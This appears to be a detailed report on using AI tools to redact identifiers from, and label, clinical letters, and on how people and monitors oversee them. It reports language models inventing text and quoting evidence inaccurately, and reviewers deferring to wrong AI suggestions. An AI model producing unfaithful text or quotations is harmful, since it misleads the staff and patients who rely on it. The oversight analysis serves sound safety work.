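Tools find dates and standard numbers easily but often miss places and local shorthand. Posada and colleagues tested four large language models on SHIELD, and none found more than 66% of the locations. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, found 97% of dates but only 58% of locations. Notes contain many dates, which made up 72% of identifiers in the Texas notes, so an overall score can hide this weakness.

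Of the 211 identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed in one run on those notes, 61 were specific to the institution, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. After Palacios and colleagues added the missing categories to its instructions, the model found 48 of the 61. They based the additions on errors in these same notes, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

Tools also have trouble with short names and nicknames. The tool in the Yellow Card test found 94% of name words longer than three letters but 75% of shorter ones. In *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, recall ranged from 61% to 100% depending on the type of identifier. The system worked from names in structured records, which did not include nicknames.

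Azure's service found 97.6% of names in the Oxford reports. The hospital in case A most needs to know what share of patients' names the service finds, but the reports contained too few of them for Kuo and colleagues to give a separate figure.

### Lost clinical meaning and invented text

A tool can reach 100% recall by deleting the whole letter. Llama-3-8B, a small model in the Oxford comparison, came close to this. It found 99% of identifiers, but fewer than 8% of the words it removed were identifiers. The rest included diagnoses and symptoms.

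Aghakasiri and colleagues took 500 wrong removals from each of several tools to find out how much such errors matter. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each removal had changed the clinical meaning, and physicians then rated the severity. For Llama 3.3, 89 of the 500 removals from the referral letters had changed the meaning (67 seriously). On discharge summaries from a public US dataset, 252 of the same model's removals had done so (195 seriously). For an older tool called Deidentify, the number was 444 (387 seriously).

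Llama 3.3 wrongly removed about 2,400 words or word fragments from the 204 referral letters. If the sample was typical, about two of these losses per letter were clinically relevant. The same calculation gives about 13 per document for the discharge summaries, which were longer.

Morpheus lost less clinical information. Rorris and colleagues checked 6,747 clinical terms and found that the system had altered 2.8% of them. It kept 99.9% of diagnoses but altered about 6% of drug names and 20% of eponyms (terms named after a person). Because Morpheus replaces names with invented ones, a disease named after a real doctor could appear under an invented name, and nothing in the finished text would show the error.

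Recall and precision do not measure invented text, so someone has to check for it separately. Kuo and colleagues read 50 outputs from each language model at each setting. Besides the text that Gemma-7b invented, they found that two other small models added comments about the task or long strings of punctuation, though this stopped once the instructions included ten examples. Fifty clean outputs cannot rule out an error that occurs once in a few hundred letters. In NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Can AI models rival humans in anonymising patient data?* (2025), Andrew Soltan, one of the researchers, called for careful validation before deployment.

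### Differences between hospitals, languages and patients

A tool's performance can vary sharply between types of report, even within one hospital group. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.95 on Oxford's general histopathology reports, which follow a template, and 0.67 on its reports of bone and joint X-rays, which do not. When a tool is used on notes from other hospitals, its performance drops most on names of institutions. The small model that Posada and colleagues trained on Stanford notes found 79% of hospital names there and 39% in an older US benchmark. Its recall for patients' names fell less, from 88% to 79%.

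Some models lose less accuracy than others when the format of the records changes. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained several models on referral letters and tested them on hospital discharge summaries. Recall fell from 90% to 64% for Qwen-7B, but from 99% to 98% for BERT, an older and much smaller model. A model's size and age don't reliably predict how well it will handle a new format, so the hospital has to test the tool on its own letters.

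Most of this evidence concerns English text. Comparing languages is difficult because researchers choose different kinds of information to remove. Rorris and colleagues discuss a German test in which a language model removed 99.2% of the characters that identified patients. That test covered only the patient's name, date of birth, number and address. It did not cover dates of care or names of institutions, which accounted for 254 of the 271 misses by Morpheus.

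Zambare and colleagues also tested whether tools protect all patients equally. They trained models on English-language discharge summaries with typical US identifiers, then replaced those identifiers with names, addresses and phone numbers generated in the style of other languages. BERT's recall was 99% on the US identifiers, but fell to 83% for French ones, 80% for Mandarin and Hindi, 77% for Spanish and 75% for Bengali. If each letter had 20 identifiers, a fall in recall from 99% to 80% would raise the share of letters with at least one missed identifier from 18% to nearly 100%. The gap between men's and women's names was generally below five percentage points.

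The large Llama-70B model found at least 95% of identifiers in every group, but it also removed much more ordinary text. Retraining the smaller models on a mixture of naming traditions worked better, raising their recall above 99% for every group. Recall stayed at 95% or more even when the researchers left the tested tradition out of the training data. Software generated the names from a limited stock, so real patients' names may be harder to detect.

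### How well people do alone

The classic figures for human performance come from Neamatullah and colleagues, who found that one person working alone caught 81% of identifiers and two people together caught 94%, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Kocaman, Ul Haq and Talby, 2023). Two such people would catch about 96% if their mistakes were independent, so the lower figure suggests that they overlooked some of the same identifiers.

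The clinicians in the Oxford study did much better than the people in the 2008 study. One clinician found 98.6% of the identifying words, compared with 95.0% for the best tool, and 96.7% of the words the clinician removed were identifiers. The two studies used different kinds of document, so the gap does not show that people have improved since 2008. Even at 98.6%, about a quarter of letters with 20 identifiers would keep at least one.

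The Oxford clinicians disagreed only when one of them had not noticed a word. Once someone pointed it out, they always agreed on whether it was an identifier. A second reader has a fair chance of catching such lapses of attention. Clinicians who know that colleagues will check their work are also likely to concentrate harder than a clerk who has already read hundreds of letters that week.

Later studies with several annotators mostly don't measure how well people find identifiers unaided. The two clinicians who prepared the *Morpheus* answer key disagreed on only 31 identifiers, in 22 of the 500 notes, but like the people who annotated SHIELD, they started from notes that a machine had already marked. Their close agreement doesn't show what they would have found on their own, and two people who trust the same marks can miss the same name. Checking AI output is a different task from annotating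 unmarked notes, so people's performance on it needs to be measured separately.

### When the answer key is wrong

The people who make the answer keys also miss some identifiers. When an identifier is missing from the key, a tool isn't penalized for overlooking it, which makes recall look too high, and finding it counts as a false alarm, which makes precision look too low.

Palacios and colleagues found that their human-made answer key had missed identifiers. Their language models removed 414 items that were not in the key. An expert examined 49 of these in context and found that all were true identifiers. Most were local terms, such as operating room codes, which the three people who made the key had missed despite being trained on this kind of identifier.

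The team then corrected the key for the ten notes where the models and the key differed most, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With basic instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall on these notes fell from 97.2% against the original key to 84.7% against the corrected one. With instructions that named the local categories and warned against removing too much, its recall against the corrected key was 98.1%. These notes were the worst cases, so recall would probably fall less on a typical set. The corrected key may still lack identifiers that both the people and the models missed, because the expert only considered terms that a model had flagged.

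A hospital that tests a tool should therefore have someone read the apparent false alarms before counting them as errors. This review also shows where staff disagree about the rules. Rorris and colleagues state that the US Safe Harbor standard does not require a hospital's name to be removed from its letterhead. Palacios and colleagues argue that hospital abbreviations fall under the standard's catch-all for unique identifying details. Under the first view, most of the misses by Morpheus would not count as misses. The hospital in case A needs to settle such questions before it scores anything.

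### Accuracy of labels

Recall and precision also apply to labels, but each label needs its own figures. Suppose the practice in case B has 10,000 entries, of which 100 are sensitive. A tool finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which is 198 entries. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is 31%. Staff would have to read 288 flagged entries to find the 90 sensitive ones, and the other ten sensitive entries would go online unless somebody found them another way.

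A correct label can also come with bad evidence, such as GPT-3.5's inaccurate quotations from adolescents' notes. Scoring only the yes-or-no label for each note would not have revealed these errors.

Aghakasiri and colleagues had Llama 3 compare short pieces of text before and after redaction and label whether the clinical meaning had changed. They then compared its results for each note with those of human annotators. The correlation was 0.78 on ten referral letters but only 0.40 on ten discharge summaries, where 1 would be a perfect match. An AI labeller that seems dependable on one kind of document can therefore be unreliable on another.

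They also tried an indirect method, in which a model predicts diagnosis codes from the text before and after redaction, and unchanged codes are taken as a sign that the meaning is unchanged. Its results had almost no useful relationship with the human judgements, with correlations of −0.34 on the letters and 0.04 on the summaries. Diagnosis codes usually stay the same when redaction removes a patient's job, family situation or medical history, although these can affect treatment. A hospital that wants to find patients with social needs should therefore test that label directly, and not assume that a tool that predicts diagnosis codes well will also identify homeless patients.

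Tools sometimes score poorly because datasets define terms differently. When Posada and colleagues tested trained models on the older US benchmark, all of the models missed almost all the ages because the two datasets define an age differently.

### Why experts disagree about labels

The Oxford clinicians agreed on identifiers as soon as somebody pointed to the word, but reviewers often still disagree about a label when they are looking at the same passage. If a letter says "probably early heart failure, awaiting scan", one coder might record heart failure, while another records only breathlessness until the scan confirms the cause. If a note says that a patient is "staying with a sister for now", one reader may see homelessness and another a family visit. Two doctors may also disagree about whether a remark about a patient's drinking would cause serious harm if a partner read it.

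Disagreement between experts makes a tool's score harder to interpret. Suppose two experts agree on 85% of notes. A tool that copied the first expert perfectly would score only 85% against the second. Another tool that scored 88% against the second expert would not necessarily be better, since it might only share that expert's habits. Asking a senior colleague to settle the disputes produces a single answer key, but a tool's score then partly measures agreement with that colleague.

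The percentage of entries on which reviewers agree can also be misleadingly high when a label is rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5 of 100 entries as sensitive but choose entirely different ones. They still agree on 90 entries, because neither marked them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, is slightly below zero in this example, so the reviewers agreed no more than if they had marked entries at random. On this scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the Oxford clinicians scored 0.895 when marking identifiers.

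Before testing a labelling tool, a practice can have two members of staff label the same entries separately and discuss the differences. Some will be oversights, which they can correct. Others will reveal a question that the written policy does not cover, such as whether to hide a remark about a relative who has since died. The practice can then score the tool separately on the entries where staff agreed from the start, because errors there are clearly the tool's own, while errors on the disputed entries may arise only because the practice has not yet decided what the label means.

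## Who should review, and what keeps their checking effective

Overseeing a redaction or labelling tool involves four jobs: checking its outputs, deciding whether to release the data, monitoring the tool, and auditing the oversight process. These jobs require different knowledge, and some pairs conflict if one person does both.

### Which jobs one person can combine

Reviewers correct individual outputs. Whoever approves the release decides who may have the data and on what terms. Whoever monitors the tool tracks errors, failures and complaints over time, and has the authority to stop it. An auditor tests whether the other jobs are working, for instance by checking whether reviewers catch errors and whether anyone acted on the last warning.

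In case B, checking an entry often also releases it, because the patient can see the entry once a staff member rejects the flag. That is acceptable for routine entries if someone more senior decides the doubtful ones. In case A, a small hospital could also have one person both check and release the dataset, but not a researcher who needs it before a grant runs out.

Reviewers can help monitor the tool because they are the first to see its errors, but they can't measure their own. If the tool and the reviewer both overlook a surname in a letter, the letter will count as clean until somebody else rereads it.

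The same person can monitor the tool and decide on releases, unless that person chose the tool or is responsible for meeting the delivery date. In either case, stopping the run would mean admitting to a bad purchase or missing the deadline.

An auditor should not do any of the other jobs for the same tool. The supplier can watch for technical faults but should not carry out the audit, because it has a commercial interest in a good result. A practice with five staff may have nobody independent enough. It could exchange auditors with a neighbouring practice, once the two have settled the legal basis for access and the duty of confidentiality.

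### What each reviewer needs to know

Records staff know what identifiers look like in local documents and which disclosure rules apply. They will recognise a bleep number, or a hospital number in a format that went out of use ten years ago.

Clinicians know what a passage means and whom it could harm. The sentence "attended with partner, who answered all the questions" contains no identifier, but a GP may read it as a sign of coercion and want to hide it from an online account that the partner can open.

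Clinical coders know rules that a doctor may not. Under US coding rules, for example, coders record "probable heart failure" as heart failure if it is the diagnosis at the end of a hospital stay, but record only the symptoms if it appears in an outpatient letter. A cardiologist who checks the tool's codes against their own view of what is wrong with the patient could therefore replace a correct code with a wrong one.

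Checking AI findings about social needs requires another kind of expertise. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes a San Francisco hospital where an AI tool searches records for 22 kinds of social and behavioural need. Social workers review the tool's assessments and suggested services before any recommendation reaches a patient.

Privacy experts judge whether details that seem harmless separately could identify someone when combined. This judgement can change a test's result considerably, because a clerk who only counted leftover names would report all of them as failures. In the Yellow Card test described in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, 13 of the 71 reports that contained names still had at least part of one after redaction. Experts decided that one of these leaks identified a person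 directly, which would make it urgent, and two did so indirectly. The other ten, such as a pair of initials, would not allow anyone to identify the person.

People without a disclosure rule to follow disagree most about details whose sensitivity depends on context. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact excerpts from documents such as emails, contracts and medical records. Participants removed 89.4% of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in any context and left 94.1% of the safe stretches of text alone, but they removed only 47.7% of the context-dependent items. Some removed nearly all of these items and others hardly any, so the disagreement came from different ideas of privacy more than from careless reading.

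The participants' combined decisions scored lower on medical documents than on any of the other six types. A hospital can probably reduce disagreement among reviewers by telling them who will receive the letters and how to handle mentions of jobs, villages and relatives, but more training in spotting names would not help much.

### The Caldicott Guardian, the clinical safety officer and the data protection officer

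A Caldicott Guardian is a senior person in a UK health or care organisation who advises on the proper use of confidential patient information. In England, the National Data Guardian issued guidance on the role under statutory powers, and the organisations it covers must give it due regard. The UK Caldicott Guardian Council's *NDG guidance about the appointment of Caldicott Guardians, their role and responsibilities* distinguishes the routine decisions that thousands of staff make about patient data every day from the complex questions that sometimes arise. The Guardian should deal with the complex questions rather than check ordinary letters.

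The Scottish Government's *NHSScotland Caldicott Guardians* describes the Guardian as an adviser who is accountable for their advice and works with data protection officers, health records managers and IT security staff. Guardians also represent confidentiality issues at board level, which the UK Caldicott Guardian Council's *Caldicott Guardian role* describes as less suitable for delegation. This makes the Guardian a good person to tell a board that a redaction project is going too fast.

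The UK has more than 22,000 Guardians, according to UKAuthority's *Call for more Caldicott Guardians in health and social care*. Many have limited support, and some may combine the role with other duties. The national guidance suggests considering a deputy. A deputy is close to essential in case B, because a question about a safeguarding letter cannot wait until the Guardian returns from holiday.

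The clinical safety officer is the registered clinician who approves the risk assessment that the NHS clinical risk standards require. In case B, the health organisation's officer judges whether the controls against a missed safeguarding letter are good enough for the tool to go live, but does not have to decide on individual entries. The practice in Dublin has no such standard, but it could ask a clinician with patient-safety training to do the same work.

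The data protection officer (DPO) advises the controller and monitors its compliance with data protection law. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, nobody may instruct the DPO on how to carry out these tasks, and the DPO's other duties must not create a conflict of interest. The EU Court of Justice held in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) that a conflict can arise if those other duties include deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data.

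A DPO can therefore advise against a release, inspect the records and audit the arrangement, but should not choose the tool, set its threshold or sign the release. If managers go ahead against the DPO's advice, the decision is theirs and they should record their reasons. A Caldicott Guardian who decides on releases should not also be the DPO, because they would then be monitoring their own decisions.

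### Who does what in cases A and B

Both organisations need to name competent people for each job, even where the AI Act does not require it. This is one workable division:

| Job | Case A: hospital | Case B: practice in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | Trained records staff, with a clinician available for unclear passages | A trained administrator, with a GP for anything that might cause harm |
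| Release decision | An information governance manager outside the research team, advised by a privacy expert | The administrator for routine entries and a GP for the rest |
| Monitoring the tool | A data manager who can halt the run | A named lead who can switch the tool off and reports to the clinical safety officer |
| Auditing the arrangement | Internal audit or the DPO | A DPO from outside the practice, or an auditor from another practice |

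#### When reviewers disagree

Suppose a letter in case A mentions that the patient won a county ploughing championship. A records clerk wants to remove this, but the clinician thinks nobody could identify the patient from it. The clerk should pass the letter to the privacy expert, who can search for the winner's name. If the name turns up and the researchers still want the detail, the information governance manager decides whether to keep it, with the Caldicott Guardian's advice if necessary. The letter stays out of the batch in the meantime, and the others can go ahead.

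In case B, the practice should keep a disputed entry hidden until someone decides. The decision needs a deadline, perhaps two working days, because the patient can't see the entry in the meantime. If the GP who wrote the entry wants to hide it, the administrator should be able to ask another GP, in case the first is trying to avoid criticism. If the two GPs disagree, the Guardian advises them and the senior partner decides.

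#### When someone suspects a pattern

Reviewers should report a suspected pattern of errors straight to the person monitoring the tool. For example, a clerk who has seen three letters from the same clinic with the consultant's mobile number still in them can report this without proof of a fault. The data manager then pauses letters from that clinic, searches the letters already processed for the same format, and tells the supplier and the DPO. In case B, the clinical safety officer also needs to know.

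If a missed detail has already reached someone who should not have it, the controller may have to report a personal data breach. The GDPR requires the report within 72 hours of the controller becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The clerk should therefore not spend a week collecting more examples before reporting the problem. Somebody other than the project's manager should approve the restart, and the clerk should be told what the investigation found.

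### Experiments with redaction and text labels

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A reviewer who accepts a needless mask over "Parkinson" makes an error of commission, while one who misses a surname because the tool left it unmarked makes an error of omission. The missed surname is usually more dangerous for the patient.

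*Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface* (South, Mowery and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of having software mark identifiers before people read the text. Seven people annotated identifiers, as well as medical terms named after people, in 1,535 clinical documents, some of which software had already marked. On the pre-marked documents, their recall was 80% and their precision was 81%, compared with 82% and 91% on the plain ones. They took about 13.7 seconds per mark on both.

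The software in that experiment had a recall of only 20%, and more than half of its marks were wrong. The annotators found far more than the software did, so they clearly had not stopped reading. But they left some of its false marks in place and saved no time.

Better pre-marking of identifiers by a tool can help reviewers. The OpenDeID project adapted an existing tool to Australian identifiers, then had two people annotate 2,100 Australian pathology reports under three different arrangements. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* reports that pre-marking made the work faster and hardly changed the quality of the annotations, although a different tool could have lowered it.

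Neither experiment shows how well people check a tool that is right 98% of the time. South and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust very precise marks too much, a risk that hospitals with good tools now face.

Labelling leaves more room for AI suggestions to influence people because several labels can seem reasonable. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label quotations from community conversations, including some about vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Labels from workers who saw no suggestions overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. Among other workers, who could see the suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

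GPT-4's suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they did make them more confident. They also changed what the data appeared to show. People applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotations when working unaided, but to 19 when they could see the suggestions.

The most serious consequence for a hospital is that the model's measured performance improved although the model had not changed. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels people made unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A medical practice that builds its answer key by approving the tool's flags would similarly overstate the tool's performance.

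The model in this experiment is obsolete, and the workers were not specialists. An experienced GP might resist more of the suggestions. But sensitivity labels involve the same kind of judgement as the labels tested here, so the risk in case B is real.

### Experiments with clinicians

Most experiments on doctors concern messages, images or diagnoses. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes one by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, and 13 to 15 of them failed to adequately address the errors. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according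 to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

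General training in AI did not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which contained deliberate errors for one of the two groups. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, and the group offered the faulty ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

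Other results are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check court documents against a list of requirements. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, though they followed some, and they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. In one analysis, the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's material were barely distinguishable from other doctors' notes. The doctors evidently weren't copying the material wholesale, but this doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

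The percentages from these experiments do not transfer directly to redaction. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion has to interpret the image again, while a reviewer who doubts a mask can look at the word underneath. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so reviewers will probably be better at spotting wrong masks than radiologists are at spotting wrong categories. Finding a name the tool missed is harder than checking a mask, because the reviewer has to read all the text.

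The experiments also included many more errors than a good redaction tool makes. Four of the 18 drafts in the message experiment were faulty, as were 12 of the 40 suggestions in the later part of the mammogram experiment. A clerk who sees one missed name for every several hundred correct marks has less reason to stay alert. The clinical experiments are much closer to the task of checking labels that interpret a patient's condition, such as "possible heart failure", and a hospital should expect even senior staff to accept some wrong labels.

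### Remedies for weak checking

#### Hiding the tool's marks

Reviewers cannot copy a model's marks if they judge the text before seeing them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what short texts reveal about their writers, annotators made their own judgement before seeing the model's answer. An expert then settled disagreements. The model still helped at that stage by finding some examples that people had overlooked, such as a remark that a dish did not look vegetarian.

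Doing this for every letter would lose most of the time the tool saves. A hospital could instead hide the marks on one letter in ten, chosen at random, and show them once the reviewer has finished. This keeps reviewers practised at reading unmarked text. It also allows a fair comparison between the reviewer and the tool, which isn't possible when the reviewer has only approved the tool's marks. The case for hiding suggestions is stronger for labels, where Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions had such a strong influence.

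#### A second independent reader

South and colleagues also measured the effect of having several people mark the same documents and keeping every mark. During training on 350 documents, recall rose from 66% with one reader to 92% with all seven. Precision fell from 82% to 61%, because the team also kept everyone's mistakes. The F1 score was highest with two readers.

Having two people read each letter that will leave the hospital may be sensible, since misses matter most there. The second reader needs to start from a copy without the first reader's corrections, or the two will tend to miss the same things. When two full readings are too expensive, having both reviewers read a small share of the letters still shows whether they apply the rules in the same way. In *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, two auditors checked 400 redacted Japanese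 records between them, and both read about 30 of these.

An AI model is cheaper as a second reader, but it may miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models that check AI-written clinical notes and found them poor at noticing what a note had left out. Five types of remedy, including changing the prompt and combining several votes, failed to make them reliable on single notes. People don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In the message experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of other errors.

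A second model may well find a surname that the redaction tool missed, because the name is still in the text. Comparing the output with the original word by word is a better way to catch a diagnosis that the tool deleted without leaving a placeholder.

#### Planted errors

Mixing letters with known mistakes into the queue gives reviewers errors to find even when the tool makes few, and the same letters can later serve as an audit test. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage to give screeners something to find.

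The planted details should be fictitious, so that the exercise exposes no real patient, and software must remove the letters containing them before release. Staff should know that planted errors exist. If managers use them to catch people out, reviewers will probably mask everything, which harms the researchers.

The clinical experiments used planted errors to measure how well reviewers check, so they do not show whether planting errors improves checking. A hospital that tries planting errors should compare how many errors reviewers miss in ordinary letters before and after it starts.

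#### Workload limits

An hourly target for letters reviewed can make proper checking impossible. In a 2006 study cited by Zambare and colleagues, people took an average of 87 seconds to de-identify a note by hand. South and colleagues report that those notes held about eight identifiers each, so each identifier took about 11 seconds. In their own experiment, each took 13.7 seconds. At either speed, a letter with 20 identifiers takes roughly four minutes.

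Someone who reads for six hours a day could therefore redact about 90 such letters from scratch. Good marks should make checking faster, but a quota of 400 letters would allow less than a minute for each. Managers can set the limit by timing a few reviewers on letters with planted errors and finding the speed at which they begin to miss more of the errors. Managers should run this test at both the start and the end of a shift.

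#### Pointing reviewers to uncertain passages

A screen can direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One of the trial's two groups also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

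This trial is good evidence that cues can help, although the benefit could be small and the trial combined two kinds of cue. Explanations are less dependable. In an experiment with 101 radiologists (*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*), step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

Evidence on flags for missing content is more limited. *CARE* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which three clinicians reviewed 75 medical summaries, some with flags marking likely omissions. An omission counted as covered if the clinician highlighted it or the software flagged it. Flags could therefore raise the coverage score even if nobody read them.

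The main difficulty with redaction is that a tool may give no warning when it misses a name, as Rorris and colleagues found with most of the identifiers that Morpheus missed. A hospital can get better warnings by running two different kinds of tool, as Burkin did, and highlighting the words on which they disagree. Reviewers still need to read some passages without highlights to find identifiers that both tools missed.

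### The case against routine human review

At two to four minutes each, the 100,000 letters in case A would take one person two to four working years to read. The benefit depends on how many of the tool's misses the reviewers catch. If each letter has 20 identifiers and the tool finds 99% of them, 20,000 remain. The wages are the same whether reviewers catch 80% of these and leave 4,000 in the data, or catch only a third and leave more than 13,000.

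People can also perform worse than the AI tool. In the study of court documents, unaided people did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. In *RedactionBench*, the best class of models scored 0.81 on the documents that people had also redacted, while the participants' combined decisions scored 0.77. A reviewer who overrules a good tool may therefore introduce errors.

But reviewers can be useful without outperforming the tool, as long as they notice different things. *For the record* cites research on speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Chen points out that the text around a redaction can reveal what it hides. A tool may mask a woman's name but leave "headteacher of the village school" beside it, which a local reviewer would spot at once. Chen concludes that AI redaction cannot replace human judgement. According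 to NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, David Eyre, one of the Oxford researchers, also wants human judgement and strong governance to remain central.

These arguments support keeping people in charge of the process and having them read the letters where their review helps most, but not paying them to approve every letter when nobody has measured what errors they catch.

Privacy is another objection, because a reviewer has to see the original. Suppose ten researchers will use the letters in a secure environment. If two clerks first read all 100,000 originals, they see every patient's name, while the researchers would have seen only the few names the tool missed, so the review could expose more than it protects. Review is easier to justify if copies will leave the hospital.

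The hospital can reduce the exposure by using staff who already have access to the records, keeping the work on a system that prevents copying, and logging who opens each record. Reviewers should pass any letter about a relative, colleague or neighbour to another reviewer. This is especially important in case B, where a receptionist may know many of the patients.

A reviewer who signs off a tool's output can be blamed for the tool's faults. If a practice gives an administrator ten minutes to check 300 flags, and a safeguarding letter then reaches an abuser, the log will record that the administrator approved the batch, but not that the practice set the pace or that the supplier knew its tool missed such letters. The National Commission raised a similar concern about frontline staff.

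It is fair to hold reviewers responsible for careless work if they had the time, training and authority to do it properly. The practice should therefore record the workload and the tool's known error rate with each approval, and let staff refuse a batch they cannot check in the time available. Its contract should also make the supplier responsible for the tool's performance, regardless of who approved the output.

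## How many outputs to review before release

A hospital that can't read all 100,000 letters in case A must choose which to read, and that choice limits what it can claim about the rest. It first needs to define a faulty letter. If any leftover identifier counts as a fault, a tool with 99% recall leaves about 18% of letters faulty (at 20 identifiers each), and almost any sample will contain some. If only a complete name, address, phone number or record number counts, the rate may be below 1%. The hospital should settle the definition before anyone opens the sample, because reviewers may be tempted to exclude faults after finding them.

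### Four review rules

The numbers of uncertain letters below are illustrative.

| Rule | Letters read in case A | What the hospital learns about the unread letters |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100,000 | None are unread, though reviewers still overlook some faults |
| Review a random sample | 300 to 3,000 | An upper limit on the share that are faulty |
| Review what the tool marks as uncertain | 5,000 | Nothing |
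| Review the uncertain letters and a random sample of the others | 5,300 to 8,000 | An upper limit on the share that are faulty |

Reviewing a random sample estimates how common errors are but corrects few of them. If 1% of 100,000 letters are faulty, reviewers who read 300 will correct about three and leave nearly 1,000 uncorrected.

Reviewing only the letters a tool is uncertain about doesn't show how many identifiers it has missed. Suppose the tool gives every word a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be an identifier, and sends a letter to a reviewer if any word scores between 0.2 and 0.8. In "Field attended alone", the surname might score 0.03 because "field" is an ordinary word. The tool leaves it in place, and if no other word scores in that range, the letter never reaches a reviewer. Reviewers could correct every letter they receive and still not know how many such surnames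 remain.

Surnames like this have caused trouble in practice. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) redacts its clinical notes with a program called Philter. Radhakrishnan, Schenk and colleagues (2023) report in *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents for information extraction* that an early version missed some names, such as "Long", "Field" and "May", because its makers had removed common English words from its lists of names.

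A separate program that scans the finished text can have similar gaps. The final scan in Morpheus missed five of the seven leftover identifiers of the types it checks for. Rorris and colleagues explain that two of the missed identifiers were postcodes standing alone between commas, while the rule required a label or a town name beside them.

For case A, the best choice is usually to read every uncertain letter and a random sample of the others. Reading the uncertain letters removes faults where they are probably most common, and the sample lets the hospital estimate how many faults the tool missed in letters it did not mark as uncertain. With 5,000 uncertain letters and a sample of 300, this takes about 177 hours at two minutes a letter, compared with 3,300 hours for reading everything. The hospital must keep the two sets of results separate, because the fault rate among uncertain letters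 can't be used to estimate the rate among the others.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of all letters is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen letters are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and at any higher rate a clean sample would be even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

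If reviewers check 300 letters and find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 1%. The hospital can therefore say with reasonable confidence that no more than about 1,000 of its 100,000 letters are faulty, but it can't say that none are.

| Letters read, all clean | Upper limit on faulty letters in 100,000 | The same limit if reviewers detect 80% of faulty letters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
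| 300 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 370 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 125 |

The last column corrects for reviewers who miss faults. If a reviewer notices only 80% of faulty letters, the sample gives an upper limit for 0.8 × *p*, so the hospital has to divide that limit by 0.8 to get the limit for *p*. For 300 letters with no faults found, the limit rises from about 1% to about 1.25%.

A small sample can easily make a tool look safer than it is. In the Morpheus results, three of 500 notes (0.6%) kept a complete detail linked to the patient. At that rate, a random sample of 300 letters would include no such failures about one time in six, so even perfect reviewers would find none.

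Even when a published audit finds no identifiers, some may remain in the records that weren't checked. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* reports that auditors found no apparent direct identifiers in 400 redacted Japanese records. If those records were a simple random sample and the auditors missed nothing, the upper limit on the share of documents with such identifiers would be 0.75%, or about 290 of the 38,841 documents analysed. The auditors did not count dates as faults, because the project had deliberately kept them for research.

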